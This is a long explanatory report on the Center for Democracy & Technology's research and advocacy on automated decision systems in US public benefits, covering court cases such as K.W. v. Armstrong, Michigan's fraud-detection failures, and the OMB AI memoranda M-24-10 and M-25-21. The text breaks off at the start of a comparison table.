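# The Center for Democracy &amp; Technology on government use of AI and public benefits

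## What is the Center for Democracy &amp; Technology, and what government AI does it study?

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) is a nonpartisan nonprofit that works on civil rights and civil liberties in technology policy. It is headquartered in Washington, D.C., and has a second office in Brussels. Jerry Berman, a former lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union, founded it in 1994, and its early work concerned the internet. In 1996 Berman organized a coalition against the anti-indecency provisions of the Communications Decency Act, according to InfluenceWatch, a website whose profile of CDT is mostly critical. The Supreme Court struck down those provisions a year later. CDT's current chief executive, Alexandra Reeve Givens, leads a staff of lawyers, policy experts and technologists. They argue before policymakers and courts in the US and Europe and advise technology companies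 on their products, according to her author profile on Just Security.

Much later, CDT began studying government software that helps decide who gets public assistance. Lydia X. Z. Brown and colleagues wrote a CDT report in 2020 on algorithms in benefits decisions about people with disabilities, before the team that now does most of this work existed.

### Teams and funding

That team is the Equity in Civic Technology Project, which CDT launched in spring 2021 and built on a student privacy project from 2018. According to CDT's *Equity in Civic Technology Project* (2021), its mission is to promote the "equitable and responsible use of data and technology by public agencies". The project writes for legislators and administrators at every level of government, and for researchers and national organizations. The 2021 document is much more hopeful in tone than CDT's later writing on benefits. In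 one example, a caseworker can coordinate support for a foster child because the school has shared the child's education record. The document's list of common issues covers open data, data sharing and data governance, but has no separate entry for AI.

CDT launched its AI Governance Lab in October 2023. *AI Regulation Heats Up* (2023), CDT's newsletter from the week of the launch, describes a unit that would deal directly with AI companies, support public interest advocates and guide policymakers on standards. Its founders, Miranda Bogen and Kevin Bankston, had both worked on AI policy at Meta. In *How the leaders of CDT's new AI lab want to shape the policy conversation*, an article from the IAPP, the privacy profession's trade association, Bogen said she wanted to move the debate from principles that everyone accepts to the details of carrying them out.

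Roughly, the Lab works on how companies build AI and the Civic Technology project works on how public agencies buy and use it, though the two overlap. CDT lists Hannah Quay-de la Vallee, a computer scientist who co-wrote its main report on AI in benefits, among the Lab's leaders. Disability rights staff also work on government AI. Anex-Ries, from the Civic Technology project, and Aboulafia, from the disability rights team, wrote *Recommendations for Policymakers and Public Administrators to Advance Responsible AI Governance Practices* (2025) for the officials who decide how agencies develop, buy and use AI.

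CDT's *Financials* reports unaudited US income of $10.5 million for 2024. Foundations gave 56% of that, corporations gave 24% (about $2.5 million), and events raised 10%. Google and Meta each gave at least $500,000, together more than 9% of the year's income. Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Uber each gave at least $100,000, OpenAI at least $50,000 and Anthropic at least $10,000. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation made a three-year grant of $750,000 in 2023 and a slightly longer one of $1.2 million in 2025, both for general support, according to its *Center for Democracy and Technology*. The Lab's funders include the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment, according to Biometric Update's *New public policy group forms to address AI risks*.

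CDT states that its donors have no influence or control over its projects, priorities or publications. Several donors sell AI or cloud computing to governments, so it is fair to ask whether they influence an organization that advises governments on buying AI. Some of CDT's work is about its donors. In February 2026, CDT (2026) announced a report on how market strategy and corporate structure shape decisions at Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, all of which except xAI are on the 2024 donor list. It is harder to judge from outside whether donations affect which topics CDT takes up. Some important benefits vendors are not on the list, including Deloitte, the consulting company behind several states' Medicaid eligibility systems, although a few donors are anonymous.

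### Who runs public benefits, and whose rules apply

Public benefits are government help for people who qualify. The federal government runs some programs itself. The Social Security Administration pays retirement and disability benefits, and another federal agency runs Medicare, the health insurance program mainly for people over 65.

Many programs for people with low incomes work differently. Medicaid pays for health care. The federal government covers at least half the cost of most care, and each state runs its own program within federal limits, including the assessments that determine how much home care a disabled person receives. In the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps people buy food, the federal government has long paid for the benefits and set most of the eligibility rules, while state agencies take applications and decide cases. Unemployment insurance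 is also state-run, but state payroll taxes on employers fund the ordinary benefits, and federal money pays mainly for administration. In some states, counties make the decisions instead of state agencies.

A state agency that uses an algorithmic system (any software that makes or informs a decision) in Medicaid must follow federal program law and the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In practice, due process means that a person who loses a benefit should get notice, an explanation and a hearing before a human officer. State law may add requirements. Colorado, for instance, requires meaningful human review when an agency uses facial recognition in decisions with legal effects. A White House instruction to federal agencies about their own use of AI does not apply directly to state agencies.

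Such instructions come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the president's budget and supervises how agencies operate. An OMB memorandum is a written directive to the heads of federal agencies. Agencies have to follow it, and its authority comes from the president and any statutes it implements. Because it is not a law, a later administration can replace it without a vote in Congress, as happened in April 2025 to M-24-10, OMB's March 2024 memorandum on agencies' use of AI.

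States do not automatically have to follow these rules when they spend federal money. In its comment on the draft of M-24-10, CDT (2023) pointed out that the draft did not cover grants and federal financial assistance. As an example, it cited local housing authorities that had bought surveillance cameras with federal crime-fighting grants and then used them to monitor and discipline public housing residents. CDT asked OMB to make each agency's Chief AI Officer responsible for risks from the "federal funding of" AI as well as from its use. The gap matters for benefits because states run Medicaid, SNAP and unemployment insurance, and CDT's 2025 report finds repeated failures of automated systems in all three.

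CDT also studies how data moves between state and federal agencies. State officials use SAVE, a Department of Homeland Security database, to check the eligibility of noncitizens and naturalized citizens. In a December newsletter, CDT (2025) warned that the department's plans to use SAVE to enforce voting laws could disenfranchise eligible voters. With two other groups, CDT has also analyzed federal efforts to obtain the sensitive information that states collect when they administer benefits.

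The formal way for an advocacy group to try to influence an OMB memorandum is to submit a public comment. In November 2023, OMB published its draft with a set of numbered questions and let anyone respond through regulations.gov. CDT sent its letter on December 5, answering five of the questions and suggesting wording for some paragraphs. The Leadership Conference (2023), writing for a coalition of civil rights organizations, dated its letter the same day, and UnidosUS (2023), the country's largest Hispanic civil rights organization, also commented. On immigration and labor, CDT referred OMB to other groups' submissions.

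Commenters on a draft OMB memorandum have little legal leverage. An agency writing a formal regulation generally has to respond to significant comments, and a court can set the regulation aside if it doesn't. OMB memoranda do not normally carry that risk, so a comment works by persuading the officials drafting the text. A match between CDT's request and the final wording is weak evidence that CDT caused it, because several groups wrote about the same draft and OMB's staff had their own ideas.

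### What agencies use the software for

The fullest account of CDT's thinking on benefits is by Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*. CDT published it jointly with the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, which supports advocates who fight technology-enabled cuts to benefits, and the authors drew on a workshop with officials, advocates, technical and legal experts and people who receive benefits. It is an advocates' document, then, though one with officials' input. The authors sort algorithmic systems by the reasons that agencies give for adopting them:

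- Cutting costs or allocating scarce resources. This may follow a budget cut, or a rise in applicants without a matching rise in funds. Arkansas's Medicaid program, for example, used an algorithm to set the number of hours of home care that a disabled person would receive.
- Reducing administrative tasks, such as data entry and mass mailings. One common tool is robotic process automation, software that records the steps a worker takes in a repetitive task (copying an address from one system into another, say) and then repeats them.
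- Improving customer service. In 2023 Arizona's Medicaid agency offered a chatbot that helped members update their addresses before their coverage came up for renewal. A chatbot is available outside office hours, but it is of little use to someone who needs a language or an assistive technology that it does not support.
- Preventing fraud and waste, through data analysis and checks on identity and documents. Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system to detect fraud, and years of litigation followed. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban add that fraud by recipients is rare and makes up only a small part of improper spending.
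- Evaluating programs, for instance by finding the point at which eligible people drop out of enrollment. The example here is thin: in 2020 New York's health department asked for information on how advanced technology could improve Medicaid's integrity and efficiency, which shows interest and not a working system.
- Determining eligibility. The California Statewide Automated Welfare System (CalSAWS) integrates and standardizes the process across counties that make their own decisions. Other systems carry information from one program's application over to another, or identify people who probably qualify for a program and have not applied, so that a state can contact them.

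These categories reflect stated purposes, and they overlap in practice. A system bought to speed up eligibility decisions can also reduce spending if it makes applying harder, and Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban think some systems save money this way. The potential harm also differs a lot between uses. A clerical tool that misreads a form may cause a delay that a caseworker can fix, but an error in a system that handles Medicaid, SNAP and cash assistance together can cause a household to lose all three.

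### Why CDT counts fixed-rule software as AI

Much of the software on this list applies fixed rules that change only when a person changes them. Some of it compares records from two databases. Some of it gives an applicant points for each answer on a questionnaire and converts the total into a level of benefit. Most people would not think of these programs as artificial intelligence, but Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban call them AI, along with machine learning and the large language models behind newer chatbots.

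They give three risks that simple and sophisticated systems share. Programmers can make mistakes when they turn a legal rule into code. The input data can be wrong or incomplete in ways a person might have noticed. And automation removes the chance to use judgment in an unusual case. Suppose a program estimates monthly income by multiplying the latest weekly paycheck by four, and an applicant has just worked one week of heavy overtime. A caseworker might notice the odd figure and ask about it, but the program will reject this applicant and every other one in the same position.

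Caseworkers also misapply rules, and the authors accept that human judgment can bias decisions. But they argue that automated failures differ in kind from human ones. Automated failures reach more people, their causes are harder to find, and they are harder to contest and repair. Applicants often cannot tell that software was involved, let alone which type.

The paper acknowledges another view, that software which only automates eligibility rules has its own uses and problems and should be treated separately. It gives this view one sentence, but there is a reasonable case for it. An auditor can compare fixed rules line by line with the regulation they are supposed to implement. A machine-learning model has no such rules to read, so the auditor has to test its results statistically across many cases and groups of people. Safeguards designed for one kind of system can be useless or needlessly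 expensive for the other. A very broad definition may also leave officials unsure what they have to report. CDT warned OMB about that kind of confusion in 2023, citing an inspector general's finding that NASA staff reported AI according to their own understanding of the term.

The broad definition seems better for studying who gets hurt and how, because a person who loses home care is no better off when the cause was a points table. But it widens the gap between CDT's work on benefits and the federal rules CDT tried to shape. M-24-10 excluded robotic process automation and other systems that follow only human-written rules, so a points-based care assessment would have fallen outside the memorandum even if a federal agency had run it.

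## What has CDT found about automated decisions in public benefits?

CDT's first large study of benefits, *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (October 2020), is mostly about care assessments like this one. Brown, Richardson and colleagues reviewed about ten years of lawsuits over algorithms that decide who gets benefits and how much, and interviewed lawyers and plaintiffs from the cases. They focused on disabled people who receive care at home through Medicaid.

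The study gives no rule for choosing its cases, and it had close ties to the plaintiffs' side. Lawyers from the Idaho and Arkansas cases commented on the draft, and one of them, Kevin De Liban, later co-wrote CDT's 2025 report. But the study does include cases that plaintiffs lost.

### Which legal arguments worked

Most of the plaintiffs relied on due process. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that due process requires a state to provide notice and a hearing before it ends someone's welfare benefits. Courts apply the same rule when a state reduces benefits. Plaintiffs can also invoke the Medicaid Act's own notice and hearing requirements. Some plaintiffs argued that the letters did not explain the cuts or that the hearings were unfair. Others argued that a tool was so unreliable that its results were arbitrary, or that the state lacked "ascertainable standards", meaning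 written criteria that a person can use to check a decision.

Plaintiffs can also sue under administrative procedure law. If new code changes how much care people get, it is arguably a new rule, and the agency should have announced it and taken public comments first. Plaintiffs have used disability law as well. The Supreme Court held in *Olmstead* (1999) that keeping disabled people in institutions without justification is discrimination, so a cut in home care that pushes someone toward a nursing home may be illegal.

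Brown and colleagues report mixed results as of 2020:

| Case | Main argument | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, *K.W. v. Armstrong* | Due process | Plaintiffs won; the court ordered a better tool and fairer appeals |
| West Virginia, *Michael T.* | Due process | The state had to reveal enough of its method for people to challenge it |
| Arkansas, *Jacobs v. Gillespie* | Due process | The state had to name the specific factors behind each cut |
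| Arkansas, *Ledgerwood* | Administrative procedure | The court stopped the state from using the tool |
| Oregon, *C.S. v. Saiki* | Due process and disability law | Pending; the court paused the disability claim while the parties reworked the tool |
| Florida, *Brandy C. v. Palmer* | Disability law | The state won, because no plaintiff had yet lost benefits |

Due process arguments worked best, although in some of these cases plaintiffs won only a better explanation and the formula didn't change. Courts disagreed about what the explanation had to include. The federal court in Arkansas wanted notices to refer to the algorithm, but the Idaho court did not require the state to mention its budget tool. No plaintiff in the table had won on disability law. A win on administrative procedure can be short-lived, because the agency can follow the proper steps and bring the system back.

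In Arkansas, Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, received 56 hours of paid care a week based on a nurse's assessment. The state then adopted a tool that sorted people into groups by their functional abilities, and his care was cut to 32 hours, though his condition had not changed. The courts blocked the change because the state's proposed rule had not mentioned the new method. Four days after one injunction, the state issued an emergency rule to keep using the tool. A court blocked that rule too and sanctioned the state for contempt. Five months later, the state brought back an amended version through the ordinary procedure. Advocates kept up the pressure until the legislature made the agency abandon the system. Brown and colleagues describe its replacement as less reliant on algorithms but "still problematic".

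CDT also reports that Arkansas cut home care hours by 43% on average. That average is uncertain, because CDT's example, a fall from 8 hours a day to 5.5, is a cut of 31%, while Ledgerwood lost 43% of his hours.

### How Idaho's budget tool worked

The most detailed account of such a system is the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), the main ruling in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. Sixteen adults with developmental disabilities brought the case on behalf of everyone in a Medicaid program with about 3,600 participants.

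Each year, an assessor working for a state contractor visited the participant, along with a guardian or relative, and ticked boxes on a six-page form. Toileting, for example, had four options, from "independent" to "total support". The assessor then typed the answers into a computer form, and the software converted them into dollar amounts that it added to or subtracted from a fixed starting sum. One plaintiff, K.C., started with $24,476.75 for 2011–12. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, bringing the total to $30,167.94 before it processed her other answers. The final total capped the cost of her care that year.

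According to Courthouse News, the benchmark budget had previously been $54,965. Brown and colleagues report that the budget of Larkin Seiler, an engineering firm employee with cerebral palsy, fell from $52,000 in 2007 to $28,000 by 2012.

The state had built the formula from its own records, many of which had errors. It started with 3,512 records and threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Another 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems, and one record showed a budget of $24 million. The software could use only 733 records, or 21% of the original 3,512. The court put the unused share at 66%, apparently counting from the records left after the state threw out the first 1,300. The state replied that 733 records were still a statistically adequate sample. The judge answered that so many known errors suggested there were unknown ones too, and noted that one region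 was substantially underrepresented.

The department's staff estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of participants too little. They knew it needed recalibrating every year, but the department had not done this. A program manager testified that lawyers had advised the department to stop testing or improving the tool during the lawsuit. In the state's defense, the average participant spent less than the tool allowed, but that average does not show how the tool affected the several hundred people estimated to have received too little.

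Originally, staff could reconsider a budget, and they raised 62% of those they reconsidered. People with inadequate budgets presumably had more reason to ask, so this figure is not the tool's error rate. The state then abolished these reconsiderations. After that, many participants could get a larger budget only if a manager decided they needed it for their "health and safety", a phrase that no statute or regulation defined. Managers did not explain their refusals, and hearing officers had no authority to change a budget. Participants could not use the assessor's scoring booklet as evidence because a publisher held the copyright. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and the state did not pay anyone specifically to help them appeal.

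In March 2016, the judge ruled that the tool's unreliability "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights" and violated due process. He ordered the state to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers on a better tool and to test it regularly. The state also had to define "health and safety", give reasons for refusals, allow challenges to the scoring material and find a suitable representative for everyone who appealed.

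The parties settled later that year, and the state agreed, among other things, to train and pay people to help with appeals, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. But the state missed a June 2022 deadline for the new tool, according to a later order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho. The plaintiffs accused the department of stalling, and the department blamed unforeseen problems. In 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the process. The state still has no fair replacement, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, which the plaintiffs' lawyers last updated in November 2025.

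The plaintiffs won nearly everything they asked for, but almost 14 years after they sued, the state had not finished the repair. The early injunction probably helped them more than the final ruling, because it restored their budgets to their pre-July 2011 levels.

### Michigan's fraud accusations

Michigan's system, MiDAS, instead looked for fraud in unemployment insurance. When it found a discrepancy in a person's file, it sent out a partly completed questionnaire, and an inadequate answer could automatically trigger a finding of fraud. Brown and colleagues report that MiDAS made roughly 48,000 fraud accusations in 2013, five times as many as the previous system, and that a state review later found 93% of the findings wrong. They took these figures from magazine articles, not from the review itself. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban put the state's liability from the resulting litigation at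 $75 million, citing the websites of two class actions.

Bad programming can produce a figure like 93%, but even a fairly accurate detector will make mostly false accusations if fraud is rare. The following numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from CDT. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, 1% of which are fraudulent, and its software catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims.

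- There are 1,000 fraudulent claims, and the software flags 900 of them.
- There are 99,000 honest claims, and the software flags 4,950 of them.
- Of the 5,850 flags, about 85% are wrong.

Under the same assumptions, the software would have to flag about 12% of honest claims for 93% of its flags to be wrong. Cutting that share to 1% would help a great deal, but the software would still produce 990 wrong flags and 900 right ones.

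The harm from a wrong flag depends on what the agency does next. Most of the 4,950 honest people lose an hour or so if an investigator phones them and looks at the file, but they face a debt and an accusation of fraud if the flag leads straight to a penalty, as it could in Michigan.

### Why notices and hearings often fail

By 2025, CDT was writing less about how to sue over these systems and more about how to run them. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban describe several themes of harm. One, which closely fits the cases above, is that software is bad at applying concepts that call for judgment, such as whether a person "needs" a service (the question in Idaho) or "intends" to deceive (the question in Michigan).

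CDT also discusses bias, privacy and wasted money. Identity checks that rely on facial recognition work less well for people with darker skin, who then face more denials and a longer process. When agencies combine databases, a wrong entry can threaten someone's benefits or expose them to a child welfare investigation. An agency that spends money on a poor chatbot could have used it to hire staff. The privacy section is the most speculative, since much of it concerns what could happen.

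CDT gives the most attention to how hard it is to contest a decision. Notices are often vague or contradictory, and a person who calls to ask about one may wait for hours without reaching anybody. Agencies sometimes refuse to reveal how a system works because a vendor owns it, a problem that CDT also tries to solve through contracts. Even a recipient who obtains the formula would need an expert. Few recipients can afford one, and the expert may not have time to study the system before the deadline.

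Hearing officers often defer to the algorithm, or have no way to reach a different result because its score has replaced the older criteria.

Weak hearings are probably the most serious of these problems, because a hearing that only checks whether someone entered the score correctly cannot discover that the score itself is wrong. CDT acknowledges that agencies often violate due process without any AI, but argues that software makes the problem worse.

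### What CDT recommends, and whether people can do it

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban put one decision before all the others: whether to use an algorithm at all. They call avoiding unsuitable uses the most effective way to limit harm. If an agency does go ahead, they want benefits recipients, frontline staff and developers to take part from the first discussion of the problem until the agency retires the system. Some of their recommendations are quite specific:

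- Recipients should have formal powers, at least to obtain information from the agency and its contractors. The agency should pay them for this work without counting the pay against their eligibility.
- The agency should spell out how far a caseworker may depart from the algorithm's result. It should track when staff overrule the system and investigate if they suddenly do so less often.
- Managers should fix repeated errors at the source. If a tool regularly gives people with cerebral palsy too little care, caseworkers should not have to correct it one person at a time.
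- Staff numbers should rise with the number of automated decisions. If reviews fall behind, the agency should consider presuming that applicants are eligible.
- Staff must be able to return quickly to a process without AI if the system fails.

All this costs money, and the authors accept that it will probably offset some of the savings that agencies hope for.

The scholar Ben Green raises a harder objection in a 2022 article on the flaws of human oversight policies, which the paper cites repeatedly. He argues that people cannot reliably do the job these policies give them. He also argues that requiring oversight can make matters worse, because it lends legitimacy to a bad system and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to the person meant to check it.

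The experiments that Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite mostly support the first half of this argument. Green and Yiling Chen found that people often follow bad algorithmic advice even when there is evidence against it. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people follow advice more closely when it matches a stereotype. Somewhat more encouragingly, Ujué Agudo and colleagues found that wrong advice swayed people less if they made their own judgment before seeing it. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban therefore suggest that agencies experiment with the order in which caseworkers see information.

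The report is not entirely consistent about human oversight. Its introduction says without qualification that oversight improves outcomes and reduces harm, citing Green's article. The report later says that a person who considers an algorithm's advice does not necessarily decide better than a person working alone.

They reply to Green that oversight has to cover the system's whole life, including the decision to adopt it, and that agencies should combine oversight with other safeguards. This answers part of his objection, because a caseworker who approves scores all day cannot fix a formula built on bad records, but a manager who tests the formula before launch might. In Idaho, staff with the power to change budgets raised most of those they reconsidered, which is some evidence that individual review can also work. Those staff had a complaint that gave them a reason to look, unlike someone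 who clicks through hundreds of routine recommendations.

Still, nobody has shown that the full program works. The paper acknowledges that existing research does not settle which techniques suit benefits decisions or what training staff need. Green's argument also implies a risk that an agency short of money will adopt the cheapest measure on the list, having a person sign off on each result, and describe the system as supervised.

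### The case for automating benefits

Leaving benefits systems as they are also harms people. The White House's *Making Government Programs Easier to Access* (2024) cites an estimate that more than $140 billion in authorized benefits goes unclaimed every year, including tax credits, health coverage, unemployment benefits and disability support. GAO's *Administrative Burden* (2025), from Congress's audit office, repeats the figure as a 2023 estimate that OMB had cited, and attributes part of the unclaimed amount to the time and effort it takes to apply. Software that fills in forms from existing records, or finds eligible people who have not applied, could reduce that amount, but by how much is unknown.

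Automation can also shorten backlogs. Brown and colleagues list an Ohio program that handles some repetitive disability paperwork and had processed 92% of its cases without a caseworker. *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value* (Sidhu and Merluzzi, 2026), an article from Georgetown University's Beeck Center, describes a Wisconsin state department that used AI to speed up occupational licensing. The department issued 35% more licenses in 2023 and 2024 than in any earlier two-year period, which brought workers an estimated $54 million in extra wages. This example involves licenses, not benefits, and other factors may have contributed to the rise. But Sidhu and Merluzzi usefully point out that much government AI is used to look for fraud and noncompliance when it could be helping eligible people get through the process.

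Another argument for software is that it applies a fixed formula, whereas two nurses may give the same person different hours of care. Whether the results are fair still depends on the formula. The Oregon plaintiffs alleged that their state's tool produced results that did not match people's relative needs, and that some people with the same or greater needs lost hours.

Treating approvals and denials differently would resolve much of the conflict between these benefits and CDT's cases. A wrong approval costs the program money, while a wrong denial can leave a disabled person without care. An agency could let software approve clear cases and have a person review every proposed denial. Virginia had a version of this in 2020 for some disability services, where staff had to review a case manually if an automated audit found someone ineligible. This approach would not help much with tools like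 Idaho's, which set an amount for each person, unless a person also reviewed each large cut.

### How far the evidence reaches

CDT's evidence shows that automated benefits systems can fail badly and that the failures can last for years, but it does not show how often they fail. Lawsuits come from places where people noticed a cut, suspected the system and found a lawyer. An appendix to the 2020 study lists tools in most states, and only a handful appear in the lawsuits. Some of the others also had problems. A Missouri audit found that the state's system had wrongly removed people who were eligible for renewal, and in Rhode Island applications dropped sharply after a new system was introduced at the same time as staff cuts. Other entries show no sign of trouble, which may mean that the system works or that nobody has checked.

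The bias in these cases could run in either direction. Famous failures make automation look worse than it is on average, but the cases leave out people who do not sue because they never learn that software cut their benefits. The cases also do not include a fair comparison with caseworkers.

*Benefits Decoded*, from Brown University's CNTR, describes a plan to use public records requests to build a national database of which state programs use algorithms, and to what extent. To learn how often those algorithms are wrong, researchers would also need error rates from before and after states adopted each system. Idaho could not have supplied these rates in 2016 because its department had never checked how many people were getting too little assistance.

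## What rules did CDT want for federal agencies' AI, and what happened to them?

OMB's draft memorandum of November 2023 would have required federal agencies to do much of the checking that Idaho's Medicaid department never did. CDT supported the draft, and its December 5 letter mostly asked for details that would make the safeguards harder to avoid. OMB issued the final version, M-24-10, on March 28, 2024, and published its responses to the comments the same day.

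### How the rules worked

The draft and the final memo had the same basic design. An agency first had to decide whether an AI use was "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting". The final memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (OMB, 2024), defines rights-impacting AI as AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. OMB also listed uses it presumed to qualify, which in the final memo included deciding who can get or keep a government benefit, detecting benefits fraud and setting penalties.

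Agencies had to apply minimum practices to all these uses. Before launch, they had to write an AI impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions and have someone outside the development team review the results. Afterwards, they had to monitor the system, train the people operating it and keep human oversight. Agencies had extra duties for rights-impacting uses, such as checking for discrimination and telling people when AI had led to a decision against them. An agency that missed the deadline had to stop using the AI.

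An agency could avoid some or all of the practices in two ways. Its Chief AI Officer, a senior official whom every agency had to designate, could determine that a listed use did not meet the definition of rights-impacting, in which case none of the practices applied. The officer could also accept that the use was rights-impacting but waive one or more practices.

CDT's letter was one of 208 that OMB received. In January 2024, CDT and eight other organizations condensed their requests into a joint list, CDT's *Priorities for Office of Management & Budget Memorandum*, which shows which organizations made each request. Eight of the nine wanted a tighter waiver process, and four, including CDT, wanted the rules to cover federally funded programs.

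### Impact assessments and bias tests

Under the draft, agencies would have to document the benefit they expected from an AI system, and CDT wanted them to compare it with the benefit of options that did not use AI. Without that comparison, an assessment could show that a system met its goal but not whether more staff or a shorter form would have met it better. The comparison would also give affected people a baseline when an agency consulted them about dropping the system. CDT thought the change would be simple because a government questionnaire for impact assessments already included a question about what other approaches the agency had considered.

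In its response to comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), OMB said the draft already told agencies to use evidence to decide whether AI suited a task. The final memo asked for a comparison with "alternative strategies" only where an agency could not quantify the benefit. CDT later developed the idea in *To AI or Not to AI* (2025), a guide for public agencies that starts with the public's most pressing problems and treats AI as only one possible solution.

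CDT also wanted agencies to publish their assessments and link to them from the use case inventory. The public versions would include figures such as the system's outcomes by demographic group. OMB turned down requests to publish more documentation because existing laws and policies limit the release of classified, personal and law enforcement information. That is a good reason to redact parts of some assessments, but a weaker reason to withhold the assessment of an ordinary benefits system.

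Agencies often lacked the demographic data they needed to check for discrimination. CDT cited a study of 25 agencies' equity plans, 21 of which named missing demographic data as an obstacle. It also quoted testimony in a GAO report that some employees would rather not know, because they think ignorance is legally safer. CDT suggested that OMB interpret the Paperwork Reduction Act and the Privacy Act in ways that would make it easier for agencies to collect and use such data to measure bias. An agency with no records on race could estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which starts with the racial makeup of people who share a surname, then adjusts for who lives in the neighborhood. CDT acknowledged that such estimates can overstate or understate a gap between groups, but considered them useful for showing which group is worse off.

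CDT's most demanding idea was to require agencies or their vendors to search for a "less discriminatory algorithm". Developers usually build several candidate models and choose one. Two candidates can be equally accurate overall but make mistakes on different people, so a fraud detector that wrongly flags many disabled claimants may have an equally accurate alternative that doesn't. Citing research by Emily Black and colleagues, CDT argued that such an alternative almost always exists and takes little extra work to find, since developers compare candidates anyway. The search is harder for an agency that buys one finished product, and it needs the same demographic data that agencies lack.

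OMB kept the bias tests. Agencies had to check whether a system performed significantly worse for some groups, reduce harmful disparities, and stop using the system for decisions if they could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination. But OMB limited the tests to data that agencies could readily get, after other commenters objected to the government collecting more personal information. It also put the two privacy laws outside the memo's scope and did not require agencies to search for less discriminatory algorithms.

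Some commenters wanted OMB to require less of vendors. They argued that nobody could exhaustively document hundreds of gigabytes of training data, and that disclosure could expose trade secrets. They proposed summaries, or rules that covered only the data an agency added. OMB replied that "sufficient descriptive information" was already acceptable under the memo, but it kept some requirements for vendors' data because flawed training data affects how a system performs. It also rejected a proposal to approve AI through the government's central security review of cloud services. OMB explained that a tool that summarizes text needs different tests depending on whether it summarizes news articles or veterans' applications for benefits.

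### Waivers and inventories

Under the draft, a Chief AI Officer could waive a practice if following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". CDT warned that this gave agencies an incentive to skip the practices, and asked for a strong presumption against waivers. It compared the problem to agencies skipping public comment on a regulation for "good cause", where courts have rejected excuses such as an agency's own efficiency goals or a bare claim of emergency. CDT also wanted OMB to report each year on whether agencies were using waivers appropriately.

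OMB kept the draft's two grounds for waivers word for word and added no presumption. It did require Chief AI Officers to certify every year that each waiver was still valid, and it required agencies to publish a summary of each one with its justification. The final memo also allowed officers to waive people's right to opt out of AI if a human alternative would impose "undue hardship on the agency", which is a fairly easy test to meet.

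CDT's strongest evidence was about inventories, because the existing ones were so poor. It cited Stanford scholars who reviewed 220 agencies and found that about three in four of those that might have had to publish an inventory had not. CDT's own review in 2023 found many entries too vague to show what a tool did or whom it affected. One description from the National Institutes of Health read only "Protection of Windows and Mac endpoints from Cyberthreats". GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' inventories, including two that listed uses the agencies later decided were not AI.

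CDT wanted agencies' AI inventories to have required fields for each system's inputs, its purpose and how the agency would measure success. It also wanted each entry to state whether the use was rights-impacting and why, and whether the agency had obtained a waiver. OMB accepted much of the second request. From 2024, agencies had to identify rights-impacting and safety-impacting uses in their inventories and explain how they managed the risks. They also had to publish a summary of each decision to exempt a listed use.

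CDT had asked OMB not to remove anything from the list of presumed uses, and to add several items. OMB removed some items and added others. Of the additions CDT requested, the final list includes monitoring tenants in public housing but does not mention interference with union organizing.

### Why state-run benefits stayed outside

The public housing item shows the limits of M-24-10. The memo did not bind the local authorities that run most public housing, just as it did not bind state benefits agencies.

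CDT asked OMB to have agencies review grants that involved AI before awarding them, and to put experts on the review boards. OMB answered that federal financial assistance was out of scope because the two statutes and the executive order behind the memo concerned agencies' own use of AI. The final memo only encouraged agencies to consider the minimum practices when they set criteria for awards.

Even with grants included, the memo's exclusion of fixed-rule software would have left out many benefits tools. OMB declined to count all automated decision systems as AI because some don't use AI. The January list included a request that OMB cover simpler algorithms already in use, but it was credited to four other groups, not CDT. Its absence from CDT's own letter is surprising, given what CDT had found in its 2020 study of benefits. OMB also specified that no system was too simple to count as AI,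 so a short formula that software had learned from past records might qualify, while a much longer one that staff had written by hand would not.

President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with state-run benefits separately. It told the Department of Agriculture, which oversees SNAP, and the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees Medicaid, to issue guidance on automated systems in these programs. Both did so in April 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the White House instruction but did not by itself cancel the guidance already published.

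### What changed in April 2025

OMB replaced M-24-10 only four months after the deadline for agencies to adopt its minimum practices. It had moved that deadline from August to December 1, 2024, after many commenters called the first date too early. Before the replacement, agencies had followed some of the memo's simpler instructions. According to Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, 94% of large agencies had publicly named a Chief AI Officer, but 89% of those officers had another main job. The privacy group EPIC, which had also commented on the draft, criticized agencies' compliance plans in *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*.

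Shortly before the replacement, CDT's *Comments on AI Action Plan* (2025) argued to the new administration that strong governance would support wider use of AI, and that the principles President Trump set in his first term had bipartisan support.

The new memo, M-25-21, is OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The administration's main reason for it was speed. OMB wanted to "lessen the burden of bureaucratic restrictions", keep safeguards in proportion to risk and let lower-ranking officials accept risks so that agencies could act quickly. It also told agencies that fast innovation must not come at the public's expense, and it kept much of the old structure:

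| Practice | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
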